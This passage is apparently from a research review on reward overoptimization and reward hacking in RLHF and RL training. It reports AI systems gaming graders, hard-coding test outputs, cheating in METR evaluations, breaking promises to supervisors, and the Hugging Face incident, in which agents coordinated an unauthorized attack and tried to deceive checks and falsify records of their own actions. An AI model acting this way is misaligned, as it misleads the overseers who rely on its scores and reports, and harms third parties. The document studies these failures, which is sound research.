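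Repeatedly updating the reward model may never produce a stable one. A reward model is stable if optimizing a policy against it and then retraining on that policy's answers gives the same reward model. Repeated retraining converges to a stable model under certain conditions, one of which is that a small change in the reward model causes only a small change in the policy's answers. Policy optimization can violate this condition, since a slight change in scores may make a very different answer the best one. The policy could then jump between exploits, as in Gleave's worst case.

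### Updating after every batch

Theory gives a reason to update the reward model more often. According to *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025), a fixed dataset limits RLHF to what the dataset's answers cover, and using labels efficiently requires sampling from the current policy.

Asghari, Chute and colleagues at Google DeepMind measured the difference in *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (2026). They trained a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model on choices simulated by a much larger reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro. In the offline version, every comparison came from the starting policy. A second version retrained the policy and its reward model from their original parameters after every 25,600 comparisons. A third updated both models after every 64 comparisons, and a fourth also chose the pairs of answers on which an ensemble of reward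 estimates disagreed most.

All three alternatives did much better than offline training. The fourth method needed fewer than 20,000 comparisons to match the offline method's result with 200,000. The offline method kept whichever checkpoint had the highest win rate on a test set, so training past the peak doesn't explain its lower score. The tenfold reduction in comparisons comes from both fresh labels and the choice of informative comparisons.

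Asghari and colleagues project that a million online comparisons would match a billion offline ones, an extrapolation far beyond the 200,000 comparisons they tested. If it holds, multiplying the online labels by 50 would have the same effect as multiplying the offline labels by 5,000, so the advantage of online labels would keep growing with scale.

Even with frequent labels, earlier online methods improved for a while and then collapsed. Asghari and colleagues prevented this by adding a small positive constant to the training signal for every answer. Without the constant, the signal was the estimated probability that an answer would beat its rival, minus one half, so training pushed the weaker answer down as strongly as it pushed the better one up. The constant changed the policy's updates and not the labels, so the collapse may have come more from unstable training than from uncorrected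 reward errors, though the experiment did not separate the two causes.

Their KL penalty was also unusual because it tied the policy to a moving average of its own recent parameters instead of to the starting model. This limits how fast the policy changes but not how far it eventually goes. Gleave thought the strongest reason to believe RLHF could work without robustness was that a penalty for moving away from the starting model might be enough. Here the policy improved without such a penalty, as the critic's argument implies it would if corrections arrive quickly enough.

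The two experiments favor the critic's account of ordinary policies whose answers people can judge. Fresh labels delayed overoptimization and made each comparison more useful, and neither experiment showed signs that the number of labels required grows exponentially. But they did not test the harder tasks for which Gleave predicted such growth. Gleave's concern about lasting damage also has some support, at least when developers let a policy overoptimize before correcting the reward model.

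### When the labels are wrong

Updating a reward model doesn't help much if the update contains no new information about V. *The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026) studies ways to improve a reward model using the policy's answers and the reward model's own scores, without new human comparisons. One of its simpler baselines trains the reward model to prefer the highest-scoring answer to each prompt over the lowest-scoring one. In the four-response example, this could strengthen the reward model's preference for the padded response C over the adequate response A.

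Human labels can have a similar effect if people are fooled. Let L be the score that would perfectly predict the labelers' choices. The error then has two parts:

U − V = (U − L) + (L − V).

Fresh labels reduce the reward model's errors in predicting human judgments, but they don't correct mistakes in the judgments themselves. More comparisons from the same people only teach the model to predict the same mistakes. Gao and colleagues mention a robotic hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it were grasping a ball. People judging from the same viewpoint would have kept rewarding the trick, however many more comparisons they made.

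Repeated retraining could make this problem worse. It keeps U close to L, so developers can optimize further before they notice a decline in approval, and the policy may reach answers where L and V are far apart. Neither Wolf and colleagues nor Asghari and colleagues could have detected this, because their simulated labelers also defined V.

Asghari and colleagues suggest helping people with comparisons too difficult to make alone, for example by having a person check an AI-written explanation of why one answer is better. This adds another network that the policy might learn to exploit. The critic thought the argument about fresh labels would extend to such schemes. Gleave disagreed, because the argument depends on people recognizing a bad answer once they see it, and these schemes exist for cases in which they can't. He thought a model might instead learn to answer "I don't know" when a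 person could not judge, and pass those cases on for closer examination. But the model would also have to recognize attacks as cases of this kind, which he considered a hard problem in itself.

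## Whether stronger policies exploit rewards more

Developers regularly move to larger policies and may keep the same reward model or automatic grader. A larger policy could exploit a fixed reward more, because it can carry out strategies that a smaller one cannot, or less, because it can more often get a high score by doing the task as intended. Two studies from 2022 seem to support different answers.

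### Two policy sizes against the same reward model

In their simulated-human experiment, Gao and colleagues optimized policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters against a 12-million-parameter reward model. They saw similar results with a 3-billion-parameter reward model. The larger policy started with a higher V and gained less from optimization. V peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both policies, and the gap between U and V was nearly the same. The larger policy also learned no faster per step, and it had moved less far from its starting point after the same number of training steps.

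Their tentative explanation treats RLHF as Bayesian inference, with the starting policy as the prior and the reward as the evidence. The earlier formula for the KL-penalized optimum has this form, so policy size affects the optimum only through the starting policy. A larger policy would then have a better prior without optimizing any harder against the reward model.

Ordinary noise gives roughly the same pattern. Suppose that V and X are independent and normal, and that the policy uses K nats of KL as efficiently as possible. Average V then rises by

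√(2K) · Var(V) / √(Var(V) + Var(X)),

and average X rises by the same expression with Var(X) in the numerator. If both variances are 1, then 2 nats raise V and X by 1.41 each. If a larger policy's answers vary less in quality, so that Var(V) is 0.5, V rises by 0.82 and X by 1.63. The gain in V is 42% smaller, while the gap between U and V is only 15% larger. (The earlier inference that noise causes no larger shortfall in larger policies therefore assumes that their answers vary as much in quality.)

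Such noise can't explain why V peaked at all. The data limit that Aouad and colleagues derived might explain why it peaked at the same KL, because that limit depends on the number of relevant comparisons and has no term for policy size. But they sampled all their answers from one 4-billion-parameter policy, so they did not test the effect of policy size.

A better starting policy can also make the peak come sooner. In the four-response example, suppose the better policy gives A and B equal probability and still produces the padded response C once in 10,000 answers. Average V rises from 1.0 to a peak of about 1.8 at about 0.5 nats. With the original starting policy, it rose from 0.2 to a peak of 1.1 at about 1.3 nats. The better policy gains less, as in the 2022 experiment, but peaks sooner because it has to change less before B becomes its usual answer.

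Gao and colleagues acknowledge that two policy sizes differing by a factor of five can't establish a trend. Later researchers have still relied on the result. Wolf and colleagues, for example, cited it to help justify using a small policy in their study of iterated RLHF.

### Sudden changes under hand-written rewards

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, varied capability much more widely. They trained agents in traffic control, pandemic policy, blood glucose control and the Atari game Riverraid, and wrote nine flawed proxy rewards for these four environments. Some proxies gave the right considerations the wrong weights, some replaced the goal with a related quantity, and some measured the right quantity over too small an area. The researchers varied the agents' capability by changing network size, training length, the precision of the available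 actions and the amount of observation noise.

Pan and colleagues found that more capable agents often achieved a higher proxy reward U and a lower true reward V. V fell for five of the nine proxies, and in four of those cases it fell sharply as the agents' behavior changed. They call these changes phase transitions.

In one case, the policy controlled a car merging onto a highway, and simulated human drivers controlled the other cars. The designers wanted short commutes, but U rewarded a high average speed. Smaller networks let the car merge, but larger ones stopped it on the ramp, because merging slows down the more numerous cars on the highway. For example, suppose there are 20 cars, and all of them travel at 20 meters per second if the car merges. If it stops instead, the other 19 travel at 22, and the average rises to 20.9. The average commute gets much worse, because one car never arrives.

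Anyone who tested only the smaller networks would have concluded that rewarding speed was safe. Pan and colleagues therefore argued that phase transitions make monitoring difficult, and proposed a task for testing methods that detect aberrant policies.

### Why the two results need not conflict

In 2022, Gao and colleagues tested whether a larger policy does worse than a smaller one at the same KL divergence from the initial policy, while Pan and colleagues tested whether a more capable policy does worse at the end of training. These results can differ, because a larger policy can do as well as a smaller one at each KL divergence and still end up worse if training moves it further from the initial policy.

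The starting points also differed. Both language models could already write reasonable answers, and the reward model had learned from similar answers. The agents in the other study had to learn their behavior from the reward, and some of the best strategies for U required abilities that the weaker agents lacked.

Greater capability enlarges the set of policies that training can reach. The highest achievable U can then only rise or stay the same, but V at the policy that maximizes U can fall. In the earlier polytope, V changed direction suddenly when a policy reached an edge. Greater capability moves the edge itself, and V may be much lower at a new corner.

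A gradual increase in ability can therefore cause an abrupt change in behavior. Suppose an honest strategy succeeds half the time, giving an average U = V = 0.5. An exploit takes ten steps and gives U = 1 and V = 0 if every step works, and U = V = 0 otherwise. A policy that performs each step correctly 80% of the time completes the exploit in 11% of attempts, and at 90% it does so in 35%, so the honest strategy gives a higher average U in both cases. At 95%, the exploit works 60% of the time and gives a higher average U than the honest strategy. A policy that maximizes U would switch to the exploit when its per-step reliability reaches about 93%, and V would drop from 0.5 to zero.

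Neither this switch nor the car's behavior on the ramp requires an adversary. One would expect an abrupt change when a policy becomes able to reach a better-scoring region. A strategic policy could also change abruptly once it could recognize that people were scoring it, but it might then exploit the reward less in tests.

### Predicting a sudden onset

Exploitation can also become common suddenly within a single training run. Suppose an exploit starts in one response in 10,000 and each training step raises its log-odds by 0.05. The exploit takes about 140 steps to reach 10% of responses, but only about 90 more to reach 90%. A developer who looked at a few dozen responses at a time would not see it for most of the first 140 steps, even though its log-odds were rising at a constant rate.

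In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) studied such takeovers in 325 training runs. They trained models with 0.6 billion and 4 billion parameters to solve programming problems in environments with known loopholes, and defined onset as the first step at which at least half of the sampled responses exploited a loophole. A policy that exploited the loophole more often before training sometimes took longer to reach onset. The learning rate, the order of the problems, the number of responses sampled per problem and chance all affected the timing.

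They then built a simulator that tracks three probabilities for each problem: a correct solution, an exploit, and anything else. It learns from real runs how an outcome sampled on one problem changes the probabilities for that problem and others. After fitting it to ten runs of the smaller model, they used it to predict the median onset for eight new training set-ups with the larger one, with an average error of 11.3%. Using five real runs of each new set-up to predict the median of five others gave an error of 23.5%.

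The simulator predicts when exploitation will take over, even though nothing in it represents a goal or knowledge of the grader. A sudden onset of exploitation is therefore not good evidence that a policy has either, though the simulator can't rule them out because it records only behavior. The result also suggests that lessons from a smaller model can carry over to a larger one when the loophole is already known. This is harder in the driving example, because the smaller networks showed no sign of the strategy that the larger ones would adopt.

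*Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) offers some evidence that models exploit rewards strategically, using what they know about the evaluator. In one coding environment, exploitation appeared only in models that also showed, when questioned directly, that they understood how the evaluator worked. At 7 billion parameters, the scores were 0.62 for this knowledge and 0.48 for exploitation. At 14 billion, they were 0.78 and 0.65. But larger models answer most questions better, so knowledge of the evaluator could rise alongside exploitation without causing it. The paper also reports that safety training can partly suppress exploitation in models that understand the evaluator, so a model with a low exploitation rate may still be able to exploit the evaluator.

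### Larger policies against fixed graders

Few experiments vary only the size of a language-model policy while keeping the reward fixed. Three from 2026 compare three or four sizes each, and their results differ on whether larger policies exploit the reward more or less.

#### Stories and two kinds of judge

*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) trained policies of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters to write stories. A 4-billion-parameter judge chose one story from each new pair the current policy wrote, and the policy learned from these choices. A separate 32-billion-parameter judge, trained with votes on Reddit stories, stood in for V.

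The smaller judge had two versions, one that wrote out its reasoning before choosing and one that answered immediately. Under the reasoning judge, V peaked near the end of training (about 460 steps) for the two smallest policies, around step 320 for the 4-billion-parameter policy and around step 130 for the largest. The largest policy still had the highest peak. Under the judge that answered immediately, larger policies did better, and V for the largest peaked at step 450.

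Gao and colleagues expected the first pattern but did not find it. The two experiments are hard to compare because optimization was measured in training steps in one and in KL in the other, although the larger policy in the 2022 experiment would, if anything, have needed more steps to reach its peak.

The reasoning judge was also more accurate on a fixed set of human-written stories, so accuracy on that set did not show which judge a larger policy would exploit less. Raychev and colleagues caution that the two judges differed in training as well as in whether they reasoned. The stand-in for V also answered immediately, so it may have shared preferences with the immediate judge. When they asked a different model to compare stories from policies trained under the two judges, it preferred the story from the immediate judge's policy in 42 of 80 cases, which is close to chance.

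#### Medical answers and a weak verifier

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) found that policy size had almost no effect on the rate of exploitation. They trained policies of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters to answer medical questions. GPT-4o-mini checked each answer against a list of criteria, and the resulting score was U. A panel of three stronger models applied the same criteria, and its score stood in for V.

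Every 25 steps, they looked at the criteria for which a policy had newly earned credit and measured what share of these credits the whole panel rejected. The share began near 39% for every policy and rose by about 25 percentage points during training. All three policies reached similar levels of U, but the larger ones reached a higher V, so they ended with a smaller gap.

V also did not peak earlier in larger policies. It peaked at step 250 for the smallest policy, step 200 for the middle one and step 400 for the largest. At the end of training, when U was highest, V was at most 1.8% below its peak.

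The quality of the verifier mattered much more. When the researchers trained the smallest policy against a more accurate verifier, the panel rejected 15% to 21% of new credits, with no upward trend. Both verifiers made nearly the same types of mistakes, such as giving credit for a two-part criterion when the answer covered only one part, but the weaker verifier made about seven times as many.

#### Images and a reward for refusing

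In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, larger policies exploited the reward less. The task was to answer harmless questions about images and refuse risky ones, but the reward depended only on the form of the response and strongly favored refusing. A much larger model judged whether each response exploited the reward and whether it was better than the policy's response before training. With this reward, the share of responses that were exploits was 42.6% at 2 billion parameters, 33.2% at 4 billion, 19.1% at 8 billion and 18.3% at 32 billion.

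Training on this reward still made 54.9% of the largest policy's responses worse. On a ten-point scale, it lowered average quality by 0.98 points for the smallest policy and by 0.64 for the largest. A second reward, which also checked for words from a reference answer, raised average quality at every size, by 0.21 points at 2 billion parameters and 0.22 at 32 billion. Improving the reward therefore raised average quality more than making the policy sixteen times larger.

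The effect of size also depended on the training algorithm. In a stress test, the reward was +5 for one exact refusal phrase and −1 for anything else. As model size increased from 2 to 8 billion parameters, the exploitation rate fell from 67.2% to 45.5% with DAPO but stayed at 67% to 68% with RLOO.

None of the three experiments establishes a law for how reward exploitation changes with policy size, and all of them use other models to judge V. A theorem in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* suggests that there may be no such law based on the reward model alone. The paper constructs two reward models and two groups of starting policies with equal average V, such that each reward model is the better teacher for a different group. How well a reward model holds up under optimization therefore depends on both the reward model and the policy.

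### When honest work pays

A larger policy may exploit a fixed reward less because it earns more reward from honest solutions. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) tested this explanation by changing how much reward was available for such solutions. In its experiments, small models solved problems properly for a period and then returned to exploiting the reward. With easier problems, Phi-4-mini kept solving them properly, but Llama-3.2-3B, which solved fewer, still returned to the exploit. A second test limited how many correct solutions could influence each training step, and both models returned to the exploit sooner when the limit was lower. Because this test changed only the reward for honest solutions, it is fairly direct evidence that scarcity of that reward drives exploitation.

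Li, Woo and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Reward Hacking*, describe a similar competition when developers add two rewards together. Suppose a policy earns one point for a correct answer and one for a short answer, and no answer can be both. A short guess always earns one point, while an honest attempt earns one with probability ρ, the policy's success rate. Guessing therefore earns 1 − ρ more points on average, which is 0.9 for a policy that is right 10% of the time and 0.1 for one that is right 90% of the time. A stronger policy gains less by guessing, but it still gains something unless its accuracy is perfect. Li and colleagues prove that an idealized form of training always ends in guessing if ρ is below 1, even if the policy starts out mostly honest.

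If brevity earns only half a point, trying to solve the problem earns more reward for a policy that is right 70% of the time, but not for one that is right 30% of the time. This may help explain why, in experiments on models of 1.7 to 30 billion parameters, a brevity weight that was safe at one size failed at another. Lowering the weight delayed the collapse but didn't prevent it. Rewarding brevity only when the answer was correct worked much better. For a 4-billion-parameter model, it raised the share of problems solved within four attempts from 22% to 58%.

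Size is also a poor guide to whether a policy will find an exploit at all. *Countdown-Code* (2026) tested eight models trained on the same exploitable reward, and only two learned the exploit, one with 3 billion parameters and one with 7 billion. The researchers then fine-tuned the others on about 15,600 examples, 1.2% of which showed the exploit. This greatly changed what they learned in later training, although Llama 3.1 8B still did not learn the exploit. A model's earlier training data may therefore matter more than a modest difference in size.

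People also give stronger models harder tasks. *SpecBench* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, found that its measure of reward hacking fell as general capability rose but grew with the length of the task. The measure reached at most 21 percentage points on tasks whose reference solution had under 10,000 lines of code, but reached 100 points on tasks with over 25,000. So a stronger model could exploit rewards less on any given task but more often in practice, if people give it longer tasks because it is stronger.

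### More training and longer reasoning

More computation during training can speed up exploitation even if the policy's size stays the same. Deng and colleagues found that exploitation started earlier when they sampled more responses per problem. This may be partly because a larger batch is more likely to contain a rare exploit.

Changing the order of training problems can delay exploitation without using more computation. Presenting easy problems first made exploitation worse, perhaps because reward from honest solutions became scarce when the policy reached the hard ones. Using the simulator to choose a better order for the same problems let training run 96.6% longer before exploitation began.

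There is less evidence about longer reasoning. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in evaluating language models, cites a benchmark of exploits by models that use tools. DeepSeek-V3 exploited the tasks 0.6% of the time, and R1-Zero, a version that DeepSeek trained further with reinforcement learning, did so 13.9% of the time. Because the two share a base model, this comparison is more informative than those between unrelated models, from which the survey draws no conclusions about the effect of scale. But R1-Zero's training both lengthened its reasoning and gave it much practice at earning automatic rewards, and either could have caused the difference.

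## Models that reason about how they are scored

Gao and colleagues left adversarial effects out of their 2022 account because their policies seemed too weak to manipulate a reward model. In July 2026, about 700 of OpenAI's agents took part in an attack on another company's servers, apparently mostly to find out how an automatic scorer worked. The weakness of models is therefore no longer a good reason to leave out manipulation. Such agents may be acting on what they know about the scorer, or only repeating the kinds of tricks that training rewarded.

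### Criteria for a strategic policy

A coding model that has learned to skip every difficult test can earn a high proxy reward U without any information about what scores it. A policy counts as strategic here only if it meets three conditions:

- It represents the scorer, so the network carries information about what earns a high score.
- That information affects its actions, so different information would lead to different behavior.
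- It acts this way in new situations, where training never rewarded the particular trick.

A "belief" about a scorer, in what follows, is just information of this kind.

A habit and a strategy may look identical in familiar situations but lead to different behavior when the model's information changes. If the test-skipping model learned that its grader now penalizes skipped tests, a habit would continue until further training removed it, while a strategic policy would stop skipping tests at once.

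*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) uses "reward-seeking" for the first two conditions. The definition covers both a model that seeks a grader's approval for its own sake and a model that seeks it to protect another goal, for instance by avoiding modification. The two may act alike while a grader is present, but without one the first has no approval to seek, while the second can pursue its other goal.

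### How verifier errors spread without a strategy

Training for mathematics and coding often replaces the reward model with a verifier, a program that compares an answer with a known solution or runs code against tests. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) analyze verifiers that accept some wrong answers. Let U be 1 for an accepted answer and V be 1 for a correct one. They assume that the verifier accepts every correct answer, so the error X is 1 for a wrong answer that passes and 0 otherwise.

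Let p be the share of answers that the verifier accepts, and q the share of accepted answers that are wrong. Average U is then p, and average V is p(1 − q). Under an idealized form of gradient ascent, p never falls. Differentiating p(1 − q) shows that average V falls whenever

p · (rate of change of q) > (1 − q) · (rate of change of p).

Whether q grows depends on how the network's parameters connect different answers. Let g, h and r be the directions in parameter space that most increase the log-probability of correct, wrongly accepted and rejected answers. Moya and colleagues show that q grows exactly when

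(h − g) · (g − r) + q‖h − g‖² > 0.

The first term is positive if the changes that favor correct answers over rejected ones also favor wrongly accepted answers over correct ones. The second term is the amount that rewarding wrong answers adds to their growth, and it is never negative.

If a policy can give three answers and has a separate parameter for each, the condition reduces to q > ½, so the rarer of the two accepted answers becomes rarer relative to the other. But real networks share parameters between answers. Suppose instead that training can adjust only how closely code follows the visible tests, with rejected code at 0 on this scale, correct code at 1 and code that hard-codes the expected outputs at 2. The condition becomes 1 + q > 0, which always holds. The table shows how this second policy changes when one answer in a thousand is hard-coded at the start.

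| Stage | Correct (average V) | Hard-coded | Rejected | Average U |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 30.0% | 0.1% | 69.9% | 30.1% |
| Peak of V | 85.0% | 7.5% | 7.5% | 92.5% |
| Later | 49.8% | 49.8% | 0.4% | 99.6% |

At first, following the tests more closely mostly turns rejected code into correct code. Once hard-coded answers outnumber rejected ones, V falls, even though this policy has no representation of the verifier. Moya and colleagues also trained a language model whose verifier reward rose while its correctness fell.

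They prove that the problem cannot be detected from the training record alone, for much the same reason that an error shared by every member of an ensemble cannot be detected from the ensemble's scores. A KL penalty also cannot guarantee fewer wrongly accepted answers without reducing correct ones. A person who reads the answers may well notice hard-coding, but only by using outside knowledge of what a correct answer looks like. Moya and colleagues add such knowledge by auditing some of the accepted answers, and a correction based on these audits reversed the decline in their language model.

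Evidence of strategy therefore has to come from something other than a growing rate of exploitation.

### Changing what a model believes about its grader

Højmark and colleagues tested directly for strategic behavior by changing a model's beliefs. They fine-tuned two copies of the same model on invented documents, such as news articles and textbooks. One copy's documents said that the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs and that OpenAI's leadership demands honesty. The other copy's documents swapped the two preferences. If each copy then does what its documents say the grader rewards, beliefs about the grader must be affecting its actions.

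The models were intermediate checkpoints of OpenAI's o3, from a reinforcement-learning run that targeted capabilities and preceded any safety training. In one test, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, then finds that it cannot finish the task without it. A late checkpoint broke its promise 87% of the time when its documents described a grader that rewarded completion, and 9% when they described one that rewarded honesty. For an earlier checkpoint, the figures were 40% and 24%. The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points during training.

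A second set of tests used arbitrary coding style preferences, such as whether to write loops or a more compact construction. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the tendency to side with the grader rose during training. Results changed much less in comparisons that left out the grader and set users, developers and a fictional EU regulation against one another, so greater obedience to the documents in general does not fully explain the rise. Training is also unlikely to have rewarded this combination of preferences, so the result meets the third condition better than an exploit found in an ordinary training environment would.

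The test has weaknesses. Both sets of documents made the earlier checkpoint break fewer promises than before, perhaps because they drew attention to honesty in general. The released o3 also had safety training that these checkpoints lacked. A model may also recognize the comparison as a test. In some transcripts, models sided with the user because they expected graders to reward that, which would make the measured gap too small.

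*Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) reports that the model in the same o3 run reasoned more about scoring as training went on. The share of alignment tests in which the model wrote that it was taking such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%, although the run contained no alignment training. Reasoning about oversight also increased more broadly, and longer reasoning did not explain the increase. Successful reward hacking in the training environments nevertheless remained very rare, so a low rate of exploitation during training is weak evidence that a policy does not reason about how it is scored.

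### Three time horizons for one model

METR, an independent organization that tests AI systems, estimates a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. In June 2026, it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run with the same agent software (METR, 2026). METR defined cheating as trying to do better by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using a strategy that the task forbids. In some cases, the model obtained information about hidden tests or expected answers.

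The estimate depends almost entirely on how one scores these attempts.

| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counts as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counts as success | Over 270 hours | Not stated |

METR does not regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement. The highest uses U without correction. The lowest is closer to V, but it assumes that the model could not have solved any of the exploited tasks honestly. Excluding the exploited attempts avoids that assumption but removes all the data for several long tasks, which matter most for estimating a horizon of this length. A high rate of exploitation therefore inflates U and also makes V hard to measure, even for evaluators who know about the exploitation. METR relied instead on other benchmark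 scores and the long-term trend to judge that the model was not far beyond the state of the art.

The test was an evaluation, so the scores did not change the model's parameters. Its cheating reflects tendencies from earlier training, but we can infer little from the rate about how strongly that training optimized U. METR also saw substantial reasoning about the test environment. Unlike Højmark and colleagues, however, METR did not vary the model's beliefs about scoring, and it suspects that the wording of prompts and tasks affects how often a model cheats. The post is good evidence that exploitation was common, but much weaker evidence that it was strategic.

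### The incident at Hugging Face

The July incident provides more evidence about models' beliefs. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a cybersecurity benchmark in which an agent must attack a program through one specified flaw and retrieve a piece of data, called a flag, as proof. The benchmark's creators estimate that 30–40% of the targets cannot be beaten this way. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorized message board. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets.

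#### What the agents were looking for

The investigators used AI agents to classify the motives stated in the reasoning of 100 of the attackers who had joined during the busiest hour. An attacker could have more than one motive. Ninety-seven wanted information about the scorer or access to it, 89 wanted solutions or records of earlier attempts, and 21 mentioned helping other agents. The main motive was understanding the scorer or obtaining its code for about 60, and finding solutions or records for about 30.

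Agents on the board worked out the correct flags within hours. They did not simply submit them, because a paper about the benchmark had led them to expect a second check on how they had obtained each flag. OpenAI had not implemented that check, but over the following days agents put a great deal of effort into deceiving it, including small experiments in falsifying the records of their own actions.

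This mistake is strong evidence that the models' beliefs about scoring shaped their behavior. The actual scorer would have given them full marks for the flags, so its rewards cannot explain why they held back. They were in effect optimizing an incorrect estimate of U. Schoen and Nitishinskaya likewise point out that a model can reason about oversight and still be wrong about it.

#### What earlier training may explain

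The behavior may not have been new. OpenAI traces most of the activity to a research model from reinforcement-learning runs it began in May and June. NASCUS's *The Inside Story on Why OpenAI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that agents in training had already used a message board in May to get help with difficult tasks, some of which they could not complete without misbehaving. If agents that used the board earned more reward, ordinary reinforcement would have made them more likely to use another one later. For this reason, Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, suspects that the problem's origin in a training run is the key to understanding it.

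METR did not examine how the behavior arose in training. Shortly before this investigation, it had called for independent investigations of such incidents, partly to determine whether particular training runs had reinforced the misbehavior, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. OpenAI seems to regard reinforcement as at least part of the explanation. Its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* lists among the lessons for alignment that reward hacking is a common problem in training and that persistence can amplify misalignment.

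The difficulty of the tasks fits either explanation. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that 93% of the tasks discussed on the board came from the hardest 22%, so a hard task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as an easier one. A strategic agent would have more reason to cheat when honest work cannot succeed, but the earlier experiments with small models showed that a policy without any strategy also exploits rewards more when honest solutions are scarce.

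A simple habit of cheating or desire for a high score does not explain some of the agents' behavior. Agents repeatedly ran experiments that could ruin their own attempts to give others information about the scorer. Many of these agents had little time left or thought they had already spoiled their chances, but others had a lot to lose. One OpenAI researcher noted that training had taught agents to collaborate in some cases, so a habit of cooperation may have carried over to a setting where nobody wanted it. The agents also mainly tried to deceive automatic checks, and the investigators found only rare and weak signs of reasoning about how to avoid detection by people.

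All these findings depend on unreliable analysis. The transcripts were far too long for the investigators to read, so they delegated much of the work to GPT-5.6 Sol, which also accounted for about 5% of the agents in the incident. The investigators caught the model making errors and uncritically adopting the attackers' point of view, and they had no time to check the classification of motives closely. The agents' mistake about the second check is better supported than the percentages because it appears throughout their messages and plans.

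### How learned exploits carry over to other behavior

Anthropic's 2025 study *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* suggests that the damage from an exploit can spread beyond the tasks where it earned reward, so correcting the grader may not be enough. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026) describes the study's design and repeats it with open models.

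Anthropic told models about several exploits, either in the prompt or through further training on synthetic documents. It then trained them with reinforcement learning on coding tasks in which those exploits worked. Models that learned to use the exploits also misbehaved in unrelated evaluations. Training on the documents alone had not increased misbehavior, which suggests that reinforcing the cheating did. This supports Gleave's earlier worry that rewarding an exploit could do lasting harm.

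The replication gave less consistent results. Golechha and colleagues trained four open models, with 7 to 120 billion parameters, on programming problems with three known exploits. When the prompt described the exploits and asked the models not to use them, all four models learned to use them under most KL penalty settings. When only the documents described the exploits, the two Olmo models learned to use them, but the two GPT-OSS models did not.

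Misbehavior beyond the exploits themselves varied widely across models, runs and evaluations. On the Frame Colleague evaluation, two runs of the smaller Olmo model gave misaligned responses 65% and 39% of the time, and two runs of the larger one did so 25% and 15% of the time. Rates on other evaluations were much lower. A comparison model with the same training but no working exploits also became slightly more prone to misbehavior, and in two models the documents alone increased misbehavior, contrary to Anthropic's result. Learning an exploit can evidently change unrelated behavior, but the size of the effect depends on the model and the training.

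These evaluations do not test for a strategic policy, because a model can blame a colleague without trying to satisfy a scorer. The belief test comes closer. Højmark and colleagues applied it to a version of gpt-oss-120b that Redwood Research had trained to exploit rewards. That version shifted towards the grader's preferred style by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model. A version of Kimi K2.5 shifted far less after similar training. Learning to exploit particular graders may therefore make some policies more attentive to graders in general, so a habit could become a strategy with no sharp boundary between the two.

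### Stated reasoning as evidence of motive

Much of the evidence that models act strategically comes from their chains of thought, the reasoning they write before acting. This reasoning can be misleading. In some of Golechha and colleagues' runs, a model worked through a problem honestly in its reasoning and then submitted an exploit anyway. This happened more often with a stronger KL penalty, and they suspect that the model had partly memorized the exploit. The behavior seems more automatic than planned, and a developer who read only the reasoning would have missed the cheating.

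Long reasoning about graders can also be too tangled to interpret. *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* describes a model that speculates about what its evaluators want it to think they want, at such length that the text "permits nearly any interpretation". Schoen and Nitishinskaya also could not tell from their model's reasoning why it took misaligned actions. A reply in the online discussion of *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* says that models often think about what a grader might check when fixing ordinary bugs too, but leaves open whether they do so to achieve some further goal.

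One critic in the debate over *Models may behave differently in graded episodes* goes further, arguing that Claude Opus, an Anthropic model, seems to obey "an overpowering urge" rather than pursue a goal such as satisfying the user, because it hardly ever acts on what such a goal would imply. The belief test, cited in reply, counters the claim that talk about graders is idle, since behavior changed when the beliefs did. But it doesn't show what the model ultimately wants, if it wants anything, because a model would pass the test whether it had an urge to satisfy whatever grader it perceives or followed a considered plan.

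As long as a grader is present, the difference between an urge and a plan may not matter much to a developer who wants to predict V, because either one makes behavior depend on information about scoring. The difference matters more after safety training. On one test of whether models falsify records, reasoning about oversight fell from 54.9% of samples late in o3's capabilities training to 2.7% in the released model, and misaligned actions fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. Schoen and Nitishinskaya say the model may have learned to behave well for good reasons, or it may have learned not to write down its reasoning about oversight.

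### Extrapolating from earlier overoptimization curves

The 2022 formulas predict V from the distance a policy has moved, d = √KL, and from constants specific to the reward model. For a strategic policy, V also depends on what the policy believes about its scorer. The two copies of the late o3 checkpoint received matched training, so they should have ended up about equally far from the original. But one broke its promise almost ten times as often as the other, so no single curve in d can describe both.

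Beliefs can also change while the parameters stay fixed. During the Hugging Face incident, the share of the board's active agents that had joined the attack rose from about 20% to over 90% within hours, as news of a breakthrough spread. Since no training took place, d did not change. The agents were still searching for ways to raise their scores, but by experimenting and sharing results, which a curve fitted to training does not account for.

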